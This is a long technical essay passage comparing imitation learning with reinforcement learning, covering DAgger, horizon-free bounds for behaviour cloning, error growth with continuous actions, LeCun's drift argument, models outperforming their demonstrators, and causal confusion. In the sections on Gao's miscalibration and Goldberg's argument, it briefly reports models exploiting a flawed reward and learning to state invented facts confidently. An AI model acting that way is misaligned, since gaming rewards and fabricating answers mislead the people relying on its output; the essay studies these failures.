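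A small μ means that an expert could recover from a mistake, but the copied policy may not have learned how. A careful driver can easily steer back from the edge of the road, but recordings of careful driving rarely show a car there. Bagnell describes a simple remedy for short tasks. The first policy takes the first step, then the teacher takes over. The teacher's actions become examples for training a second policy on the situations the first one causes. Repeating this for every step stops errors from compounding, but requires H separate policies.

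Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a more practical method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It works as follows:

1. Start with an initial policy, for example one cloned from ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the current policy perform the task.
3. For every situation it gets into, have the expert record the action they would have taken. The policy stays in control.
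4. Add these records to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best on validation runs.

The expert can share control with the copy in early rounds. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) gives the rule as β × expert + (1 − β) × copy, where β is the expert's share.

DAgger's guarantee requires a "no-regret" learner, one whose average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Bagnell explains that with such a learner, either the pooled examples become too hard to fit with an error of ε, or at least one of the policies makes only about Hε mistakes over the whole task. In the 100-step example, Hε is one mistake per run.

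In the driving game, plain cloning failed three or four times per lap. With the same number of examples from the teacher, DAgger quickly cut failures to nearly zero, which plain cloning never achieved with any amount of data.

DAgger's drawback is that it takes up the expert's time. Twenty rounds of ten 100-step runs require 20,000 answers. Two hundred ordinary demonstrations of that length contain just as many, but people often produce those in the course of their work. For DAgger, someone has to watch a flawed policy and keep saying what they would do, without seeing the effects of their advice. The policy also has to make its mistakes in the real world or in a simulator. Collecting the answers takes much less effort if the expert is a program. In the DAgger paper's experiments, a person supplied the steering for a racing game, but a near-optimal planner supplied the moves for Super Mario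 Bros. On-policy distillation of language models also uses a teacher model instead of a person.

### Counting ruined runs instead of wrong steps

Foster and colleagues showed that plain cloning is not as poor a choice for long tasks as the quadratic bound had suggested for years.

The older analysis combines two inequalities. Suppose a learner has n demonstrations and chooses among |Π| candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. Its error rate per step is at most about log|Π|/n. If an attempt lasts H steps and can earn at most R in reward, the lost reward is at most about RH times that error rate. Together, the inequalities give a bound of about RH log|Π|/n, which grows with H² if every step can earn a point, because R then equals H.

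Both inequalities are tight, but for different patterns of mistakes, and a copy can't have both patterns at once. For example, 1,000 runs of 100 steps with an error rate of 1% contain 1,000 mistakes. These could all fall in ten runs that go wrong at every step, or there could be one in each run. For a given number of demonstrations, the error rate is highest when the mistakes are bunched, while the damage per mistake is greatest when they are scattered.

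Foster and colleagues therefore look at ρ, the chance that the copy and the demonstrator disagree at least once in a whole run. For a demonstrator who doesn't act at random, the proof has three parts:

- The lost reward is at most R × ρ, because a run without any disagreement loses nothing.
- ρ is the same whether one runs the demonstrator and checks the copy's choices, or runs the copy and checks the demonstrator's. The two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. Moving from the demonstrator's situations to the copy's own therefore adds no extra factor of H.
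- ρ is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies' distributions over whole runs. This distance is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all possible runs, where P and Q are the probabilities that the two policies give to a run. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no run in common.

Since log-loss cloning is maximum likelihood over whole runs, standard theory says that it makes this distance small. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is

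lost reward ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

which doesn't contain H. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the copy loses at most 14% of R, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand. For neural networks, which have infinitely many possible settings, a measure of the network's complexity replaces log|Π|.

This is consistent with the earlier table, which keeps the error rate at 1% as the task gets longer, whereas Foster and colleagues keep the number of demonstrations fixed. A demonstration that is twice as long contains twice as many examples, which can make the copy more accurate if the same rule applies at every step.

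If each step has its own rule, they don't help in this way. The rates below leave out constants, and |Πₕ| is the number of candidate rules for a single step:

| Reward | Same rule at every step | Separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| At most R for the whole task | R log\|Π\| / n | HR log\|Πₕ\| / n |
| Up to 1 per step, so R = H | H log\|Π\| / n | H² log\|Πₕ\| / n |

A transformer, the usual type of language model, applies the same weights at every token, so it falls in the shared-rule column. If a correct answer earns 1 point and any other answer earns nothing, R is 1 however long the answer is. The bound then does not depend explicitly on H, though longer answers may need a more complex model.

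These results weaken the case for DAgger. Its bound is about μH log|Π|/n, so with μ = 1 and a shared rule it only matches plain cloning in the per-step case. Foster and colleagues also built a task with two states and two actions where no imitation method can guarantee a loss below a constant times H/n, even if it can consult the expert during training.

Access to an expert during training can still help with particular tasks. In one two-step example, the demonstrator's first move is so complicated that cloning needs a very large number of demonstrations to copy it. DAgger can learn a simple correction at the second step instead of copying the first move well. This advantage does not depend on the length of the task.

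Imitation is harder when the demonstrator sometimes acts differently in the same situation, as writers do. The worst-case loss then shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n. Leaving out constants and minor factors, coming within 1% of R takes up to 10,000 × log|Π| demonstrations instead of 100 × log|Π|. The bound for a fixed R still doesn't contain H. But if every step earns points, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with H², and consulting the expert doesn't remove this growth in the worst case.

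### Tests on walking, shooting and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by varying the horizon H from 50 to 500 steps while holding the number of demonstrations fixed. They used Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk by moving its joints, and BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player shoots at enemies. They rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average total stayed at 1. In Walker2d, the copy's shortfall was largely independent of the horizon. In BeamRider, it shrank slightly as runs got longer, perhaps because longer runs contain more data.

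The text experiment was less favorable. A small GPT-2-style model learned to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order, and a second model learned from its output. With the number of examples fixed, the second model did worse as the strings got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex expert and therefore a larger class of policies. In support, they show that a measure based on the size of the expert's weights grew with H. Their explanation is plausible, but the measure is only a rough proxy for complexity. The same pattern was much milder in a simple car game with obstacles.

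None of these experiments used human demonstrators. The experts in Walker2d and BeamRider were trained with RL, and the copies were deliberately given the same network design, because the theory assumes that the learner can represent the expert. The experiments therefore test the theory where its main assumption holds, and they can't show how often it holds when the expert is a person.

Bagnell's driving game suggests that a learner sometimes can't represent the demonstrator exactly. If it could have done so in the game, more data should eventually have eliminated the failures. But the learner was a linear formula applied to a simplified image of the screen, and human steering is unlikely to follow such a formula exactly. Bagnell considers the assumption of exact representation far too strict in general. The steering angle was also continuous, which causes a separate problem.

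### Why steering angles are harder to copy than tokens

A copy can exactly match an expert's choice between left and right, or between tokens, but it will almost never output exactly the same steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example. A learner can use n exact samples of a function that doesn't change too fast to estimate it to within about 1/n, but the chance that the estimate differs at all from the true value is still 100%. In that case ρ is 1, and the horizon-free bound is just the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing.

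The question then becomes whether small deviations shrink or grow. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a system in which a single number x measures how far a machine is from its intended path. With a growth factor of 1.1, their rule is

next x = ±1.1 × x + correction

The sign is fixed, but the learner doesn't know it. If it is plus, an uncorrected deviation grows on the same side of the path, and the right correction is −1.1x. If it is minus, the deviation switches sides at every step as it grows, and the right correction is +1.1x. An expert who stays exactly on the path never shows which sign is the true one. Whatever fixed multiple of x the learner uses as its correction, deviations grow by at least 10% per step under one of the two signs, so an error of one millimeter can grow to almost 14 meters after 100 steps.

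In this small example, a policy with memory could use one step to work out the sign and then correct the deviation. In systems with more dimensions, memory may not be enough. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that for some unstable systems, the error of every method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can grow like 2ᴴ until it reaches a ceiling. Over 20 steps, that multiplies a small initial error by about a million.

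They also found exponential growth in systems that look safe, where disturbances die out quickly both when the machine is left alone and when the expert controls it. For some of these systems, the error of a smooth policy without memory grows at least as fast as 1.05ᴴ, again up to a ceiling. That is a factor of about 130 over 100 steps. The copy causes the instability by reacting wrongly to deviations. In a simulation of such a system, the loss on held-out demonstrations kept falling during training while the policy's performance got worse. Random commands did better than any of the learned policies, because the system settled down on its own.

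Offline RL has these limits too. The proofs hold even if the learner knows the reward, because it still doesn't know how the machine responds away from the expert's path. It would learn this from trying actions, as online RL does, or from more varied demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the expert's runs are spread widely enough, plain cloning avoids exponential growth in error.

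Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyze two remedies that robotics researchers already use:

- *Action chunking* means predicting several actions at once and carrying them out without looking at the new situation in between. Within a chunk, the copy can't react wrongly to its own deviations. If the machine is stable by itself, these deviations fade. Many robots meet this condition approximately, because a fast low-level controller moves the arm to whatever position the policy requests.
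- *Noise injection* means disturbing the expert's actions slightly during some of the demonstrations, so that the records show how the expert corrects deviations. It works for machines that are stable only under the expert's control.

Zhang and colleagues proved that each remedy keeps errors from growing exponentially under its own conditions, without anyone labeling the copy's mistakes. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, cloning with enough noise performed as well as more elaborate interactive methods. In Humanoid, DAgger could do worse than simply adding noise because its early policies performed so badly.

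The lower bounds are worst cases, so they show that errors can grow exponentially, but not that they commonly do. Walker2d also has continuous actions, and its copies showed no such growth over 500 steps. Still, a low prediction error on recorded demonstrations is not enough evidence that a robot policy is safe to run.

### When the model cannot match its source

Tokens are discrete, so language models avoid the problem of inexact actions. But the guarantee for cloning assumed that the demonstrator was among the candidate policies, and no language model can represent the distribution of all internet text exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when that assumption fails, a situation statisticians call *misspecification*.

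Suppose the best available model has a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the source, measured over whole texts of H tokens. Next-token training may produce a different model whose squared distance is around ε²H, up to a ceiling. If ε² is 0.0001 and the text is 1,000 tokens long, the squared distance could be about 0.1 instead of 0.0001, ignoring constants. More data doesn't solve this, because the worse model scores better on the training objective.

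The growth is linear in H if no candidate model gives near-zero probability to tokens that the source uses. Otherwise, a single token that a model gives zero probability can make the logarithmic loss infinite and the result arbitrarily bad.

Rohatgi and colleagues then asked whether a better objective would help. They proved that any method that adds up a separate loss for each token can produce a model whose error is larger than the best available model's by a factor proportional to H. The same applies to some interactive methods, including training one policy per step. But the proof uses models with separate parameters for each position, unlike transformers, and the best model in its example differs from the source by only 2⁻ᴴ, which is still tiny when multiplied by H. The result for the ordinary logarithmic loss is more worrying because it doesn't depend on such tiny errors.

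A method that compares the probabilities of whole sequences can avoid the factor of H, but it requires a difficult optimization in which two models compete. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that, for a simplified class of language models, no efficient algorithm can almost entirely remove the dependence on H if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. The data contain enough information to do better, but extracting it may take too much computation.

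### LeCun's drift argument

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, has argued that language models are "doomed" because they write one token at a time. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes his slides on the argument. Each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If these errors are independent and the model can never recover from one, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is 0.1%, this probability is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000.

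In this case, a copy never recovers from its first mistake. Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* but treats independent, permanent errors as an assumption that needs testing. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself conceded in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman that independence is a strong assumption.

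The formula also keeps e fixed as answers get longer, which the theory of cloning gives no general reason to expect. If the model can represent its source, the chance of an error anywhere in the answer need not increase with length, so the error rate per token can fall. If it can't, the known penalty for next-token training is roughly proportional to length under the condition above. This can still ruin a very long answer, so the theory doesn't rule out LeCun's pessimistic outcome. But it doesn't show that text models must drift exponentially, and the exponential lower bounds for continuous actions don't apply to tokens.

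Recovery makes an even larger difference. Suppose that a model on the right track goes wrong with probability 0.1% per token, and that a model on the wrong track corrects its error with probability 1% per token. The probability that it is on the right track levels off at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001), or about 91%, and is essentially the same after 10,000 tokens as after 1,000. LeCun's formula is the special case in which the probability of correction is zero.

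Language models sometimes correct themselves. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong intermediate answer, revise it and finish with the right one. Whether it can depends on the task. In the bracket experiment, a model can't take back a wrong closing bracket, so a single mistake makes the whole string wrong. If only the final answer counts, as in some mathematics problems, the model may have plenty of chances to fix an error. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, likewise concludes that how fast reliability declines during generation depends on how the output tokens are correlated.

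LeCun's argument isn't a reason to prefer RL either. In posts quoted on a Japanese-language page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always err"), he wrote that RLHF may reduce e, but the model still writes token by token and so is still subject to exponential divergence. He proposes to stop generating text this way. If models can recover from errors, though, RL may help more than he allows, because it can reward a model for recovering from a bad start.

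The Decoder reported that LeCun, in a debate with Adam Brown, again criticized token-by-token prediction and argued that language models lack a basic understanding of physical reality. His warning about exponential drift has more mathematical support for robots, with their continuous movements, than for text.

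## Theory: what demonstrations leave out, and when a copy beats its teachers

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter essay, argues against the common assumption that a language model can't become smarter than the people whose writing it copies. The theory of cloning seems to support that assumption, since its bounds all measure how far a copy falls short of its demonstrator.

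The claim does hold under some conditions. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) consider a group of experts who all answer the same questions equally often, and a model that reproduces the mix of their answers perfectly. The model's expected reward is then the average of the experts' rewards, so it can't exceed the best expert's. This no longer follows if the model picks its answers some other way, or if each expert mostly answers questions they know about.

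### How a copy takes a vote

Suppose three experts answer questions with two possible answers. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A copy trained on all three learns how many of them gave each answer. It can then choose each answer in proportion to how many experts gave it, or always give the most common one.

| Experts who are right | Share of questions | Copy that answers in proportion | Copy that gives the most common answer |
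|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 34.3% | always right | right |
| Two | 44.1% | right two times in three | right |
| One | 18.9% | right one time in three | wrong |
| None | 2.7% | always wrong | wrong |
| **Overall** | 100% | **70%** | **78.4%** |

A setting called the *temperature*, τ, moves a language model from the first behavior to the second. The usual implementation raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, a two-to-one majority becomes four to one, and at 0.1 it becomes 1,024 to one. Lowering the temperature therefore acts as a majority vote, without a reward or further training. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can work even with a single expert who knows the right answer but sometimes answers at random, because the random answers rarely match.

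With eleven such experts instead of three, the vote would be right about 92% of the time. But the gain depends on the mistakes being independent. If the three experts learned from the same faulty textbook and always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 70% of the time, the same as each expert alone. In an intermediate case, they share a misconception on 20% of the questions and are each independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each expert still scores 70%, but the vote of three scores 76.6%, and adding more experts with the same misconception could never raise it above 80%.

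A vote can also make things worse. In the toy car example, most drivers took the worse side of the branch, so at a temperature near zero the car always takes that side and scores 8 points instead of 8.6.

### A chess player trained on weaker players

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small transformers to predict the next character in written records of human games from Lichess, a chess website whose database has about a billion games from the period they used. They trained each model only on games by players up to a certain rating, and didn't give it the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, to estimate the model's rating.

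At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The weakest model's games support the voting explanation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 increased the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The model's estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. We would expect this if weak players usually choose reasonable moves but sometimes make blunders that differ from player to player.

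Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. In positions common enough to compare, moves did vary less in the datasets that included stronger players. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three datasets and leaves out most middle-game positions, which occur too rarely to compare. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions no human expert could. Chess programs that play far better than any human reached that level by other means, such as playing against themselves.

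### Experts who write about what they know

A vote treats all experts alike, but people write more about some subjects than others. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the voting effect *skill denoising* and describes two other ways a copy can outperform its sources.

The first is *skill selection*. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 60%. If each writes half the text in each field, a faithful copy also scores 60%. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, the copy scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%, even at a temperature of 1. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, a copy can beat both only if the better expert on a question also tends to be the one who writes about it.

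*Skill generalization* means combining facts from different people. One person may know which town a singer comes from, and another may know which country the town is in. Neither can say which country the singer comes from, but a model that has learned both facts might. Abreu and colleagues argue that this can happen if the network is biased towards simple solutions and combining facts is simpler than memorizing every answer. Of the three effects, only skill generalization applies to questions no demonstrator could answer. It is also the hardest to predict, because it depends on how the network generalizes.

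To test these ideas, Abreu and colleagues invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places and trained GPT-2, an early language model, on sentences by simulated experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered correctly more than 80% of the time. On a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, accuracy stayed close to the experts' own level, as the theory predicts. In the selection experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model could still become highly accurate if there were enough experts and they kept mostly to their own subjects.

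The simulated experts' mistakes in the first experiment were independent by design. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people who know little about a subject often share misconceptions, so they don't expect voting to work everywhere.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives a different reason to doubt the ceiling, which is that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Someone compiling a list of products and their prime factors can choose 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8,633, 89, 97". A model that reads from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. Similarly, scientists can write the results section of a paper because they have run the experiment, but a model would have to work out what they found. A model can therefore keep improving at its training task long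 after it has passed human ability.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes between predicting a mistake and being prone to it. An actress who knows someone well enough to predict their errors can act them out without being as error-prone herself. The distinction matters less to a user, who sees only the output. When sampled at a temperature of 1, even a perfect predictor of human text repeats people's mistakes as often as they make them. Yudkowsky's argument removes a limit on how capable a model can become by learning to predict, but how to make the model use that ability is a separate question.

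Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, responded to the post. He agreed that such models are predictors and could become much smarter than people in the limit, but he asked whether a model's most useful thinking goes into predicting what a person would write or comes from making that prediction. For example, one could ask a model for the outcome of a news story, then ask it to continue a text in which a person reasons about the outcome step by step. If the second answer is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. Christiano expected the second method to be the most useful one for most economically valuable tasks.

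He also argued that a task's difficulty is little evidence of a model's ability if the model performs the task badly. For example, if a rock, paper, scissors player sees the opponent's move in advance but in encrypted form, perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but the player can win a third of the games by choosing moves at random.

Jan Kulveit accepts Yudkowsky's conclusion but not the comparison with being human. Brains also predict their sensory input, and without limits on accuracy that task is as hard as predicting all text. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar point. Kulveit thinks the important question is what a system with limited resources will learn. Predicting a person's random slips would usually waste effort, but the easiest way to predict their systematic errors may be to reproduce the thinking behind them, in which case the predictor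 does imitate people.

A commenter called titotal proposed training a very advanced model on human chess games only and having it play Stockfish. He expected Stockfish to win easily, because the model would have learned how people play. Tom Shlomi replied that the order of the text matters. If the records named the winner before listing the moves, a user could start a record with "White wins" and might get superhuman play.

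In later reviews of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader objected that the title overstates the argument, since training a system to predict doesn't settle what kind of system results. The reader also considered the question academic by 2024, because developers were by then adding RLHF and synthetic data. That fairly describes finished models, but pretraining still consists of predicting text, and developers still need to know what a model can learn from it.

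### Acting on someone else's knowledge

A copy can also do worse than its demonstrator if the demonstrator knew something that isn't in the records. Leo Gao explains in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* that the copy then acts as confidently as the demonstrator but lacks that knowledge.

Take an assistant who books visits to a firm's offices in London and Paris by email. In nine cases out of ten, she already knows from a phone call which office the client wants, and otherwise she asks. Six clients in ten want London. She never makes a mistake, but the phone calls aren't in the training data. If the emails give no clue, the best prediction of her reply is

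P(reply | email) = Σ P(reply | email, office) × P(office | email)

where the sum covers both offices. A copy trained on enough emails will ask 10% of the time, book London 54% of the time and book Paris 36% of the time. It books the wrong office for 43% of clients. The formula is equivalent to guessing which office the client wants and then behaving as if the client had said so, which is how Gao describes the problem.

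Lowering the temperature doesn't help. The copy then always books London, is wrong 40% of the time and never asks anyone. Training on more emails doesn't help either, because the copy has already learned the right probabilities.

The mismatch can go the other way. A model that knows more than the demonstrator will ask questions whose answers it doesn't need. The two can also differ in skill. If a person who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, a model that copies them but is bad at mental arithmetic will use one too rarely.

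Developers can address this without a reward by adding the missing information, such as notes from the phone calls, to both the records and the model's input when it is used. But people rely on a lot of knowledge they never write down, and Gao warns that if a developer forgets to include something, the model's output won't show that it is guessing.

A reward addresses the problem directly. Suppose a correct booking earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and asking loses 0.1. Asking first earns 0.9 points, while always booking London earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so RL will favor asking. Gao notes the usual risk that the model exploits a flawed reward. Developers often limit this risk by penalizing the model for moving away from the cloned policy, but the standard penalty discourages better calibration as much as any other change. Gao suggests looking for a penalty that falls lightly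 on calibration fixes and heavily on other changes.

### Mistaking a guess for evidence

The problem can get worse after the first guess. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two closed boxes, one with a prize inside and the other with a frog. In the recordings, an expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on these recordings, but not told where the prize is, learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, so the probability that the prize is inside is 50%. But the model then predicts with certainty that it is, because every choice in its training data came from an expert who knew where the prize was.

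Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. The model treats its own action as if the expert had chosen it, so it infers something about the hidden fact from a choice that contained no information about it. To avoid this, the model has to treat its own actions as interventions, written do(a) in causal inference. It can then learn from an action's results, but not from the fact that the action was chosen.

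They also simulated a slot machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. Compare the hypothesis that lever 3 is best with the hypothesis that lever 1 is:

- The lack of a payout makes lever 3 less likely by a factor of three, since the best lever fails 25% of the time and the others fail 75% of the time.
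- If the expert had made the choice, it would make lever 3 more likely by a factor of six, since the expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and any other lever 10% of the time.

A deluded model multiplies the two, which doubles the odds that lever 3 is the best rather than lever 1, even though the pull lost. Its probability that lever 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%. A model that treats the pull as an intervention lowers that probability to about 8%.

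In one of the published runs, the deluded model settled on lever 3 almost at once and kept pulling it, although the lever paid out only five times in 20 rounds. Two of the three deluded runs ended up favoring a wrong lever, while all three runs with interventions came to favor the best one. These six runs are only illustrations, but the calculation explains their results.

The same thing can happen when a language model writes. Its own earlier sentences become part of the text it continues, and if it treats them like sentences by a well-informed person, it takes a fact it invented as evidence that the fact is true. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small if the rest of the text reveals the hidden information, and large if the text is ambiguous.

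It also limits Shlomi's proposal of asking for a winning game. Of the hundred recorded drives in the toy car example, 72 scored 10 points. In 42 of these the car passed the branch on the right and was lucky, and in 30 it passed on the left. If a model learns from these records with the scores attached and a user asks for a 10-point drive, the car goes right 42 times out of 72, or 58% of the time. Its average is about 8.8, better than 8.6 but well below 10, because the model copies drives that were lucky, and asking for 10 points doesn't make that luck recur.

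Correcting self-delusion doesn't require a reward. As in DAgger, an expert supplies the right action during training while the model stays in control. DAgger becomes less useful as the copy gets better at predicting the expert, but without the expert's answers, self-delusion remains however good the model and however large the dataset. Ordinary recordings aren't enough in general, because if the model chooses a different action from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next, and another recording may involve a different hidden fact.

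This cure also leaves the policy starting with a guess. The policy picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, acts as an expert would if that hypothesis were true, and learns from the result. Statisticians call this Thompson sampling, and it works well for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It is also the behavior that worries Gao. Whether it is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong first guess would do.

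### The brake light

Giving the learner more information can make the copy worse. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine cloning a driver from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the copy may learn to brake when the light is on and ignore pedestrians. Such a copy doesn't brake in time, because the light comes on only after the car brakes. A copy trained with the dashboard hidden would have to learn when to brake from the view of the road.

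Including the previous action in a policy's input can cause the same problem. If a driver brakes for ten consecutive steps in every hundred, a policy that repeats the last action is wrong only when braking starts and stops, so it is 98% accurate on the recordings. But when that policy drives the car, it repeats its own last action, so if it starts without braking, it never brakes.

de Haan and colleagues cite driving results by Wang and colleagues from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The two policies had the same design, but one also saw the car's past positions:

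| Policy's input | Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information predicted the recordings better but drove much worse. In their own experiments with synthetic demonstrations, de Haan and colleagues added a small symbol to the screen of several Atari games to show the previous action. In Pong, too, the copies that saw the symbol had lower prediction error but scored fewer points.

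They train one network to act with many different combinations of inputs hidden, then work out which inputs the demonstrator used. In one version, they ask the expert what to do in situations where the resulting policies disagree most, so they need no reward. In the other, they let the policies perform the task and compare their total rewards. Both versions worked on two simple control tasks, but comparing rewards led to better final performance, and asking the expert didn't help on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for earning a high reward.

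Later methods avoid both questions to the expert and rewards:

- *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals specifically with policies that repeat the previous action, and needs only the recordings.
- Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the situation in which a task starts to find out which inputs to hide. They tested this on two simple control tasks.
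- *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the human demonstrator was looking, so that the copy learns to attend to the same things.

Using a reward doesn't always fix this problem either, especially if the reward comes from people's judgments. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reports that researchers found the same confusion in reward models trained on human preferences in three robot tasks, even with many comparisons.

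### Demonstrations that teach a model to make things up

In a question-and-answer dataset, the hidden information is what the writer knows and the model doesn't. Yoav Goldberg (2023) uses this to argue that language models need RL, and credits the core of the argument to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. The more common argument is that training on demonstrations penalizes a model for wording a good answer differently. That had not convinced Goldberg, because supervised training seemed to work well anyway.

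Goldberg's argument concerns requests for facts that the model has to know, as opposed to creative requests or questions about a text that the user supplies. Suppose a training example asks for the causes of a disease and gives the correct answer. If the model already knows the causes, training teaches it to use that knowledge. If it doesn't, it may memorize the answer, which does little harm. But if it generalizes, it learns to answer such questions confidently whether or not it knows the answer. The person writing the examples can't easily prevent this without knowing what the model knows.

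With RL, the model writes its own answers, and invented ones usually score badly. But the size of the penalty determines when guessing is worthwhile. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing is always worthwhile. If a wrong answer loses 2 points, guessing is worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right, p, is above two-thirds, because only then is the expected score, p − 2(1 − p), positive. Goldberg adds that RL can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never says it, so he suggests teaching the phrase with some demonstrations first. Even then, the model may start using it too often.

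The argument also applies to distillation. In 2023, developers were training publicly available models on the answers of OpenAI's models. Goldberg expected this to work well for following instructions but badly for factual questions, because the student model and its teacher have learned different facts. The student may make up facts that the teacher had learned but it had not, and decline to answer questions it could have answered.

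Goldberg's claim that supervised training can't solve the problem is too strong if RL means learning by trial and error. A developer could test the model on each question, keep the demonstrations for questions it gets right, replace the other answers with "I don't know", and train the model to imitate the result. Because the developer has to check the model's answers, this would still count as RL for Goldberg, who includes any method that uses outside scores. His argument does show that human answers written without regard to what the model knows aren't enough.

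### Working that never reaches the page

Finished text also leaves out most of the work behind it. Yudkowsky notes that people may spend hours or days on a text, while a model has to predict each token in a fixed number of computing steps, which he guessed to be around 200 for GPT-4. A person can take an hour to write a rap battle that the model has to predict as it goes. Kulveit replied that people can also improvise rap battles, but few can improvise a scientific paper.

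In the factoring example, someone working by hand might divide 8,633 by each prime in turn, starting with 2 and failing 23 times before 89 works. The finished text leaves out these divisions and gives only "8,633 = 89 × 97". A model trained on it has to get from the number to its factors in one step, and if it can't, it learns to write two plausible factors as confidently as if it had checked them. If the text included all 24 divisions, each step would be a small calculation that a model could learn to copy.

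The discarded attempts also show how to notice a mistake and what to do next, much as DAgger's extra examples show how to steer back from the edge of the road. A published proof rarely includes the approach its author abandoned. Imitation can teach a model to recover from mistakes if someone records these attempts, and training on written reasoning does this without a reward. RL doesn't need the record, but some of the model's own attempts have to succeed.

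## Experiments in simulators and games

In simulators and games, researchers can train imitation and RL on the same recordings and score both in the same way. For years, the results of such comparisons conflicted. Some researchers found that offline RL did far better than cloning, while others found that cloning did better on both expert and flawed demonstrations. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) tried to work out which conditions favor offline RL, even when cloning gets expert demonstrations.

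Offline RL struggles mainly with actions that rarely appear in its fixed dataset. Q-learning picks the action with the highest estimated value, and it can't correct an overestimate without new trials. Kumar and colleagues mostly used Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a method Kumar had helped develop, which is designed to keep value estimates low.

### When only a few steps matter

If the records come from a perfect expert and the task has no helpful structure, offline RL has no advantage over imitation learning. Both methods do badly in situations missing from the records, because they have no data on what to do there.

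The comparison changes if only some states are *critical*. Kumar and colleagues call a state non-critical if many of its actions lose very little reward, at most ε/H each, where ε is a small number and H is the horizon. Choosing such an action at every step then loses at most about ε over the whole task. A robot arm reaching for a cup can approach it in many ways, and only the moment of grasping needs precision. A robot walking through a wide hall has many good directions, but it has only one or two at a narrow doorway, and every step on a cliff path is critical.

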